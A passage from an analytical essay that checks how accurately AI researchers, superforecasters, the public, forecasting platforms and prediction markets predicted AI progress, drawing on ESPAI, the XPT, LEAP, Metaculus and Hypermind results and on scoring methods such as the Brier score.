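ChatGPT provides a better test. OpenAI released it about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it met five more of the milestones. Researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years, so the delay ratios are around 0.03 to 0.06. The error was even larger under the survey's own definition, which counted a task as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it in less than a year. OpenAI finished ChatGPT within three months, so all five tasks were already feasible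 when researchers answered, and the correct forecast was zero years. A stricter judge might have rejected ChatGPT because it often made up facts, and waited for a later model. But GPT-4 arrived in March 2023, so waiting for it would hardly have made the researchers' forecasts more accurate.

Researchers also did badly at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander put the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't done so by June 2023.

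One group of researchers did very well, but a similar group did very badly despite having six more years of evidence. Alexander suspects that many respondents don't use a model of AI progress, but pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and would pick the same number in any year. The 2016 answers fit this explanation, since 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, for tasks as different as building with Lego and writing Python.

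Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates for tasks slipped by a median of three years. They would have slipped by six if researchers had always named the same number of years, and not at all if researchers had a fixed view of when each task would arrive. Some slippage was sensible, because StarCraft and Angry Birds had taken longer than expected. But the date for answering simple factual questions also slipped by five and a half years, and the date for answering questions with no definite answer slipped by six, just before ChatGPT could do both. The 2016 result therefore looks partly lucky, because many researchers seem to have answered roughly "ten years" for medium-hard language tasks in both surveys, which was a decent guess in 2016 and a very poor one in 2022.

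The next survey went out in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and drew 2,778 respondents from six venues. About 250 people forecast each task. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11, for an average of one year earlier. Because fourteen months had passed between surveys, the expected wait had shortened by about two years. That is a modest revision for people who had just seen five of their forecasts fail within months. Their date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, although that question had not resolved. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues had no notable effect on opinion, so it doesn't explain these changes.

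The 2023 survey also had seven new tasks, two of which already look settled. Researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents can now do this kind of work. The forecasts were a little cautious, but being two years off the median is an ordinary error, much smaller than the errors of 2022.

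Few outcomes are in for the December 2024 survey reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), and the most striking so far is in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

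### How wording and sampling affect the scores

All the 2016 scores above come from respondents who named years. Those who gave probabilities often gave more sceptical answers about the same task. For example, the first group gave a machine-written song an even chance of reaching the US Top 40 within ten years, while the second group's median probability for the same period was 27.5%.

A grader's verdict can therefore depend on which half of the survey they use. If no such song had charted by the ten-year mark, the first group would get a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a better score of 0.08. If one had, the first group would still get 0.25, but the second would get 0.53. The two halves also differed on grouping unfamiliar objects, which AI achieved in five years. Researchers who named a year expected it to take 4.5 years, which was nearly right. Those who gave probabilities put the chance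 at 50% within ten years, so AI took half the time they expected.

Levermore compared the two versions of the question for ten tasks. People asked for probabilities gave later forecasts than people asked for years on five tasks and earlier forecasts on two, and there was no difference on the other three. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. People who name years will tend to score better when progress is fast, but that alone doesn't show that naming a year makes people think more clearly.

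Results also depend on how answers are combined. Levermore scored the median answer to each question, while the 2023 paper averaged respondents' probability curves. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and found that using medians instead of averages greatly changed the combined curve, but had very low confidence that this was an improvement. A task's predicted date may therefore differ between publications partly because they combined answers differently.

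*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias, anchoring and framing effects as limits of expert surveys. Anchoring happens when the numbers in a question pull answers toward them, and half of the ESPAI forms mention specific numbers of years. Selection bias is the more common complaint. Researchers who respond might see AI differently from those who don't, and only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, down from 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016.

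AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for such a survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but about 10% is typical when invitations go to more than 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on the survey's questions. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The organisers also tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered.

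Much of this defence concerns a different charge, that worried researchers inflated the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction, but one part bears on dates. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and in 2023 they expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than other respondents did, so a representative survey would have given somewhat earlier dates. Even if half of all the researchers contacted had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would bring the average date forward by only about a year, whereas the forecasts that ChatGPT proved wrong were off by four to ten years.

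AI Impacts concedes that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth on any given question. Their errors might still cancel out when combined, as they seem to have done for the number of tasks achieved by 2023. But nearly all the checkable errors in 2022 were in the same direction, and averaging can't remove those.

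## Panels that asked experts and superforecasters the same questions

The ESPAI surveys show how far off AI researchers' forecasts were, but not whether other groups would have been more accurate, because only researchers took part. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked specialists and superforecasters the same AI questions in several studies, including the XPT in 2022 and LEAP since 2025. Those two studies also compared both groups with members of the public.

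### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the two numbers. The experts mostly worked in university departments, research labs and think tanks, on risks such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated the questions online in separate groups and forecast again. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for more debate and another revision. In the fourth stage, everyone could revise their forecasts one last time. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after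 those dates.

That account gives the number of questions as 59. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172, probably because it counts each year separately when a question asks about several. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants had roughly the same evidence as the researchers who answered ESPAI that summer.

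Three of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on a benchmark. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. AI did better on all three than either group expected. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group gave to the actual results.

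| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Average of these and a question on the Mathematical Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Each percentage is presumably the chance the group gave to AI scoring at least as high as it did. If so, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would get 50%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was close to that, but the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU was far below it, meaning they had thought a score that high very unlikely.

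The three benchmarks weren't independent tests, because a forecaster's success on all of them depended on whether they expected language models to keep improving quickly. Together they provide only a little more evidence than a single question, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts by perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. If the tests had been independent, the ratios would have multiplied to give about 17 to 1.

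The tournament also had few AI specialists. Only five domain experts, compared with about thirty superforecasters, answered the question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two enthusiasts could have changed the experts' figures considerably.

The superforecasters spent months debating the specialists, so their result can't easily be blamed on ignorance of the specialists' arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views on threats to humanity, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The gap between the groups' benchmark forecasts also remained when the tournament ended.

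### Near-equal accuracy over all 38 questions

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were no less accurate than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations of accuracy among participants. That is like moving from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

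The experts' lead on AI didn't carry over partly because they were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

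Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the AI experts' better benchmark forecasts were due partly to having specialised in a field that happened to advance quickly, and less to insight into how fast it would move. Two climate questions and four AI questions can't establish this, but they are a reason not to treat the gap between 24.6% and 9.7% as purely a difference in knowledge.

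Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, equivalent to about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Taking the median of participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to about the 84th percentile.

Yet individual participants beat neither the "no change" baseline nor the baseline that assumed trends would continue. The median forecasts did slightly better than "no change", though the evidence for this is weak, and didn't beat the trend baseline. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. In any year without a given disaster, a forecaster who gave it a 3% chance will score worse than a rule that assigns it no chance. The result is therefore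 little guide to forecasts of AI benchmarks, where scores were climbing.

### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers might plausibly consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most participants take part in any given wave of questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between August 18 and September 15, 2025.

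For many numerical questions, panelists give a median and their 25% and 75% quantiles. If a panelist is well calibrated, about half of the outcomes should fall between those two quantiles, and graders will be able to check this as more questions resolve.

The experts in LEAP disagree a great deal with one another, but their professions don't explain why. Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert with each other on each question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists are no more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry are no more excited than the other experts. "Expert" in LEAP therefore means someone who knows the subject professionally, and it is hard to tell from the group medians whether technical knowledge in particular improves forecasts.

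One LEAP question, which describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, will need careful grading. In the paper's first version, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one. Readers pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

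The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario wins the vote. A panelist might be certain that most colleagues will choose the moderate scenario and still expect a quarter of them to choose the rapid one. This panelist should answer 25%, even though they think the rapid scenario has no chance of winning. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism in November 2025 and reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. In 2030, a grader should compare that number with the actual share of votes rather than score it as a probability.

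### LEAP forecasts that AI has overtaken

Few of LEAP's questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already passed some of the forecasts.

| Question | When asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by end of 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% | under 23% | under 23% | at least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
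| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | early 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | roughly level in July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard ones in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025. His own forecast for the end of 2026 had been 23%, which he says was well above the average in all three groups.

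A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven percentage points, and the experts' forecast for 2026 equaled about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 53% would mean eight. The reader added that when the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, but three different ones between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to what AI could already solve.

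This is a fair point about how much AI had improved, and a test of 15 problems is an unreliable measure. But it doesn't make the forecasts accurate, because the question asked about the best single model. Some panelists also expected rapid progress, including the quarter of superforecasters who expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

The forecasts were closer on the time-horizon question. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Those forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months from the 1.5 hours that panelists were shown. METR's May result for Anthropic's Mythos model, 3 hours and 6 minutes, was above the public's median but below those of the experts and superforecasters. Todd's remark that AI reached in April what "most" had expected for December is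 therefore true only if we round the forecasts to three hours.

Still, after METR's result, the experts and superforecasters could be right only if the horizon grew by just over 10% in nearly eight months. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

LEAP has also asked what share of work AI assists. Todd reports that most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the true figure was 5.7%. The panelists guessed too low, but they had been given a bad starting figure. Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey listed the November 2024 level as 2%, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version of the paper put that level between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

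Panelists who said 4% were therefore predicting that the share would double. If the 4.1% and the 5.7% come from the same method, the share grew by about 40%, less than the panel expected. The panel's number was still too low because its starting point was too low. The range for 2024 is so wide that this question is weak evidence for or against the panel's accuracy.

### When AI will beat the superforecasters

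In its fifth wave, LEAP asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of AI models with human forecasters. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters by July 2026. They hadn't clearly beaten them. A statistical test for a difference in accuracy between a system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far too high to rule out a tie. All three medians will probably prove too late, the superforecasters' by the least.

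Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that this makes the superforecasters optimists about AI. In their written reasons, many said the benchmark's design would favour machines. Many of its questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where AI gains more from access to data than from judgement. Testing also happens every two weeks, so, in one panelist's words, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

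Good Judgment reasonably argues that the superforecasters were predicting the result of a particular test, so their early date needn't mean that they expected machines to match them at judging a war or an election. Their forecast was still the best on the question asked, and they seem to have reached it by studying exactly how the question would resolve. They also knew the subject better than anyone else on the panel, since it was their own work.

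### A forecast that was already out of date

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a separate study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in which it asked specialists and superforecasters when AI would reach various abilities relevant to biological weapons. One was matching a team of leading virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Both groups thought this was years away, but existing models could already do it.

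This was a mistake about the present, like the ESPAI forecasts that ChatGPT proved wrong, which concerned tasks that were already feasible when researchers answered. The time-horizon survey had a milder version of the problem. Its 1.5-hour starting point matched METR's published results, but a model with twice that horizon already existed and METR hadn't yet reported on it. The organisers supplied the outdated figure, so panelists can't fairly be blamed for it. Panelists in the virology case didn't have that excuse, though few people have time to test every new model on laboratory problems.

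The panels' published medians mix two errors. A group that reasons well about trends but starts from last year's models will make forecasts that are about a year too slow, and better information would fix most of that. Better information about today's models will help less if the group also expects progress to slow down when it doesn't.

### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared the groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

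Todd's comparison draws heavily on LEAP questions that he had answered as a panelist. He compares the groups' medians with the outcomes and adds evidence from ESPAI, public statements and *AI 2027*. This is a reasonable way to find out whether people predicted slower or faster progress than occurred, but a weaker way to rank the groups, because one person chose the questions and they lean towards mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI companies have concentrated their efforts and done best.

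Grading forecasts before their deadlines also makes forecasters as a whole seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. Suppose a panel expects a score of 30% by the end of 2026, and the best model reaches 50% in September. The panel's forecast is already too low, but a forecast of 70% could still prove correct because three months remain. Todd's own revenue forecast, for example, may prove too high, but that was still open when he wrote.

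This problem doesn't overturn Todd's main conclusion. The programming forecasts were so far too low that no later result can make them right, and the XPT benchmark forecasts, whose deadlines had passed, were also too low. But any overestimates of progress will only show up later. Todd himself says most forecasters were right to be cautious about the economy, since they expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now and he sees none.

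He counts three of his five formal forecasts as falling within his stated ranges and two as predicting much too slow progress. In early 2025 he was unsure whether AI would keep to the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, so he often picked a number halfway between. That was sensible given his uncertainty, but it made his forecasts too low when the faster trend continued. Other panelists may well have hedged the same way.

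The weakest part of the ranking is the order of experts and superforecasters. It fits the XPT, where experts gave the AI results two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. It also fits LEAP's first three waves, where Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, but that experts tended to expect more progress when they disagreed. By 2026 the order had partly reversed. Superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for beating ForecastBench and a slightly longer time horizon for the end of the year. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

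The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the superforecasters moved about twice as far and closed about half of the gap. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at changing their minds in response to evidence. Nobody knows yet whether the new forecasts are more accurate, but a reader who judges superforecasters in 2026 by what they said in 2022 is judging opinions that many of them no longer hold.

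The differences between experts and superforecasters have usually been small compared with the errors they shared. On LiveCodeBench Pro, every group's average forecast was below 23%, but the best model scored at least 33%, or 53% by Todd's figure. Relying on the most accurate group would have brought a forecast only a few points closer to the result.

### Whether the superforecasters had a fair test

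Superforecasters earned their title on questions that were mainly about geopolitics. Most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2% of a year's competitors in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, and the rest did very well on Good Judgment's public site. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that the tournament's best forecasters stayed accurate for several years, so their skill was real, but they showed it on questions such as whether a government would fall by June. On many such questions, it is safest to start by assuming that things will stay as they are. That assumption works badly for AI benchmarks, where a score can triple in a few months.

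Defenders of superforecasters also object to the test conditions. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench leaves out teamwork, more advanced ways of combining forecasts, and the revision of forecasts as news comes in. The same objection applies to LEAP, whose panelists fill in surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which asked for several forecasts and the reasons for them. A professional team would spend far longer on a single important question.

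Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the XPT, which offered teams, months of discussion, prizes for accuracy and several chances to revise. Its superforecasters still gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred. The complaint about revision still holds, because participants couldn't change their answers after October 2022, and many would surely have raised them within weeks of ChatGPT's release. A client who pays for continually revised forecasts would have had better numbers by 2023. But people who consult forecasts about AGI want to know what will happen years from now, so a forecast that becomes accurate shortly before the event is of limited use to them.

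Lack of effort doesn't explain the superforecasters' results well either, at least compared with the experts. In LEAP's first three waves, 47% of the superforecasters' written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

Some members of LEAP's public sample had forecast in earlier studies, and Murphy and colleagues compared those who had been accurate there with those who hadn't. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other, which suggests that forecasting skill on other subjects doesn't lead people towards a particular view of AI. The comparison covers ordinary participants, whose skill varies less at the top than that of superforecasters, and it looks at what they predicted about AI, not how accurate those predictions were. But the result is consistent with the XPT, where the people with the best records on world politics had no advantage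 in predicting how fast language models would improve.

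## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Unlike XPT participants, people on forecasting platforms and prediction markets could change their answers when ChatGPT came out. Updating forecasts continually should make platforms more accurate than an annual survey, but it also makes their accuracy harder to measure.

### How many forecasts become one number

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus' combined forecast, called the community prediction, is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Suppose five people have forecast 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The ordinary median is 20%. But if the first three forecasts are old and count once each, while the newer 40% forecast counts twice and the newer 60% forecast three times, the total weight is 8 and the halfway point falls on 40%. Because forecasts lose weight as they age, the community prediction can change even if nobody changes their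 mind. For questions about a number, Metaculus averages people's probability distributions instead.

In 2023 the site had a second figure, the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result away from 50%. One argument for that adjustment is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. If ten people reach 70% from ten different clues, the clues together justify more than 70%.

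Polymarket and Kalshi use real money and set prices by matching orders. A trader who pays 30 cents for "yes" is matched with one who pays 70 cents for "no", and the winner collects the dollar. Manifold uses play money, and traders can always trade with a program that raises the price a little with each purchase of "yes". On all three platforms, a trader's influence depends on how much they stake, so one confident trader with a large account can outweigh a hundred small ones.

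### When to score a forecast that keeps changing

Suppose a question about an AI milestone is open for two years. The community prediction is 10% for the first twelve months, 40% for the next nine and 95% for the last three, and AI reaches the milestone. The platform's Brier score is 0.81 on the first day and 0.0025 on the last. Its average over the two years is 0.54.

A researcher who gave a 20% forecast in a survey on the first day scores 0.64. That is better than the platform's score for the same day, but worse than its average score and much worse than its final one, because the platform had up to two more years of news. A fair comparison would use the platform's forecast from the day of the survey, or from some fixed time before the outcome.

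Two of the best-known scores in the field are almost identical, but comparing them gives almost no evidence about which source was better. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the 2016 researcher survey, and Metaculus reported 0.207 for its community prediction on AI. The researchers had answered once, 5.5 years before the date on which Levermore scored them, while Metaculus averaged its scores from each question's first forecast until the question closed. The two sources also answered different questions.

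### Metaculus' record on AI questions

The 0.207 comes from *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), in which Metaculus scored all of its resolved AI questions (64 yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date). The analysis was partly a reply to a claim, based on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions, that the site's yes-or-no forecasts on AI were "near chance".

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
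|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

*Lower is better. The baseline says 50% to every yes-or-no question and treats all values in a question's range as equally likely.*

Metaculus argued that a Brier score of 0.207 was respectable because the questions were hard. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, even a forecaster who says exactly 30% will score 0.21 on average. In a simulation that assumed perfect calibration, the community prediction scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

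This is good evidence against the claim that the forecasts were badly calibrated. It doesn't show that they were very informative, since always forecasting 50% is an easy baseline to beat, as it was for the 2016 survey. The site's average Brier score across all subjects was about 0.13, so its AI forecasts were clearly less accurate than its others, though the AI questions may also have been harder.

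The result for questions about numbers and dates is stronger. The community prediction's error was 44% below the baseline's, and when Metaculus resampled the questions, the community prediction did as badly as the baseline less than 0.1% of the time. But the questions covered AI laws, export bans, company funding and the popularity of research fields as well as AI capabilities. Metaculus warned that a good record across all these topics doesn't guarantee accuracy on any one of them.

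The evidence on whether Metaculus forecasters expect AI progress to be too slow has changed over time. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021) looked at 64 questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. Up to 40 overdue questions were still unresolved, and their results could shift this finding in either direction. The person who wrote those questions had promised to resolve them within weeks, but Dillon noted 18 months later that this hadn't happened.

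Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with cash prizes. Of these, 69 had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that. Prieto found no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

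Prieto gives reasons to doubt that these results show AI advancing quickly on tests while the rest of the world lagged behind. The computing questions relied on a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing. So the finding about benchmarks is probably the most relevant to AI progress, and it agrees with the XPT's results on MATH and MMLU.

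The tournament forecasts were also only a little better than chance. Prieto used a log score on which a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely gets zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% scored below zero. Peter Mühlbacher, a Metaculus researcher, objected that the comparison was unfair. Prieto had scored the forecasts when each question closed, and many of the questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site. The objection is reasonable, but within the tournament Prieto found no sign that forecasts made further ahead did worse.

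### The Hypermind contest

The most striking miss by a platform came in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy, asked them to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, graded the first set of forecasts. On MATH, where the best score had been 6.9%, the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and AI reached about 68%. They also somewhat underestimated progress on a test of video understanding, but overestimated it on a test of image recognition with deliberately misleading pictures.

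Both language-model results fell in the far tails of the forecasts. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that forecasters had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and the actual score was 50.3%. Hypermind's software contributed to the narrow ranges because it limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety had no such limit and gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of doing better than 50.3% by 2026.

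The 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. Had it come out a day later, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The outcome of a single benchmark question can therefore depend heavily on when a lab publishes. But even with a day's delay, Hypermind's forecasters would have been wrong by about three years, because they hadn't expected AI to pass 50% on MATH until 2025.

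Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and Metaculus had forecasts for the same benchmarks and date. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, reports that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, near the middle of the range he predicted. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar but slightly higher, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

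Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of news. Their range for MATH contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range for that benchmark. In July 2022 their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing techniques would give 74.2%. A participant in the contest thought that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, which would mean that the prizes for accuracy had not attracted better-informed forecasters. The participant also thought that the traders may have stuck too closely to the current record because the site displayed it next to the question.

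Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The upper part of that ranking was shaky at the time because the XPT's forecasts were for 2024, and he judged them by how plausible Metaculus forecasters found them a year later, which favours Metaculus. The XPT's forecasts for both benchmarks have since proved too low, which supports his order, but the evidence is still only two benchmarks whose scores tend to move together. A reader of the first post noticed that the Metaculus date for an Olympiad gold medal had hardly moved after the MATH result, so even the highest-ranked crowd didn't update all its related forecasts.

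### A million resolved questions

A much larger study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. According to *Tel Aviv University Study* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects over a decade. On average, the forecast probabilities were very close to how often the events happened. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, adds that this was already true early in a question's forecasting period, when little information was available.

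Forecasts about technology were consistently too high, as were those about military conflicts and international relations, while forecasts about elections were too low. Forecasts are too high if, for example, events priced at 40% happen only 30% of the time.

This bias can be consistent with the Hypermind results, where forecasters expected too little, because a forecaster can be too hopeful about deadlines and too cautious about how well a model will do once it exists. A typical technology question may ask whether a company will launch a product by some date, and launches are often delayed. Prieto's results were split in a similar way, with benchmark scores exceeding the forecasts and most other quantities falling below them. The bias is also for technology as a whole, and AI questions could differ. Lowering every market price on AI because of it would therefore be a mistake.

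### Markets on which company has the best model

Polymarket and Kalshi also let people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month, usually settled by first place on a public leaderboard. These markets resolve often, so they could quickly show whether traders' probabilities are calibrated. They reveal very little about how fast AI is improving, because the same company might still come first if every company's models improved twice as quickly. With only weeks to go, a trader can also do well by assuming the current leader will stay ahead unless a rival is about to release a new model.

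Employees of AI companies may know when a release is coming. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. One person who took part in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Someone else with that knowledge could have used it to make the forecast more accurate. Inside information like this would improve a market's score without making the other traders better at forecasting.

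Real-money markets could cover more useful questions. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as bank failures and measles outbreaks, with $3.8 billion in trading. It suggests that markets could also track AI milestones. For now, Metaculus and Hypermind provide much better evidence about forecasts of AI progress than real-money markets do.

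### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus runs a series of forecasting contests called FutureEval, in which AI bots compete against a team of ten of its professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, the bots answered 297 questions. The professionals answered 99 of those, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the right answer a probability of 60% instead of 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 93% of the time (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, equivalent to 60% against 49%. Four individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer round.

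By July 2026, the best AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one system also ranked above them for the first time on questions from prediction markets. These questions are arguably a better test of judgement than the other half of the benchmark, which a program generates from data such as share prices. But Dominus notes that forecasters see the market's price from ten days earlier. Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that systems may simply be copying that price, and cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market's. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, the first since 2024.

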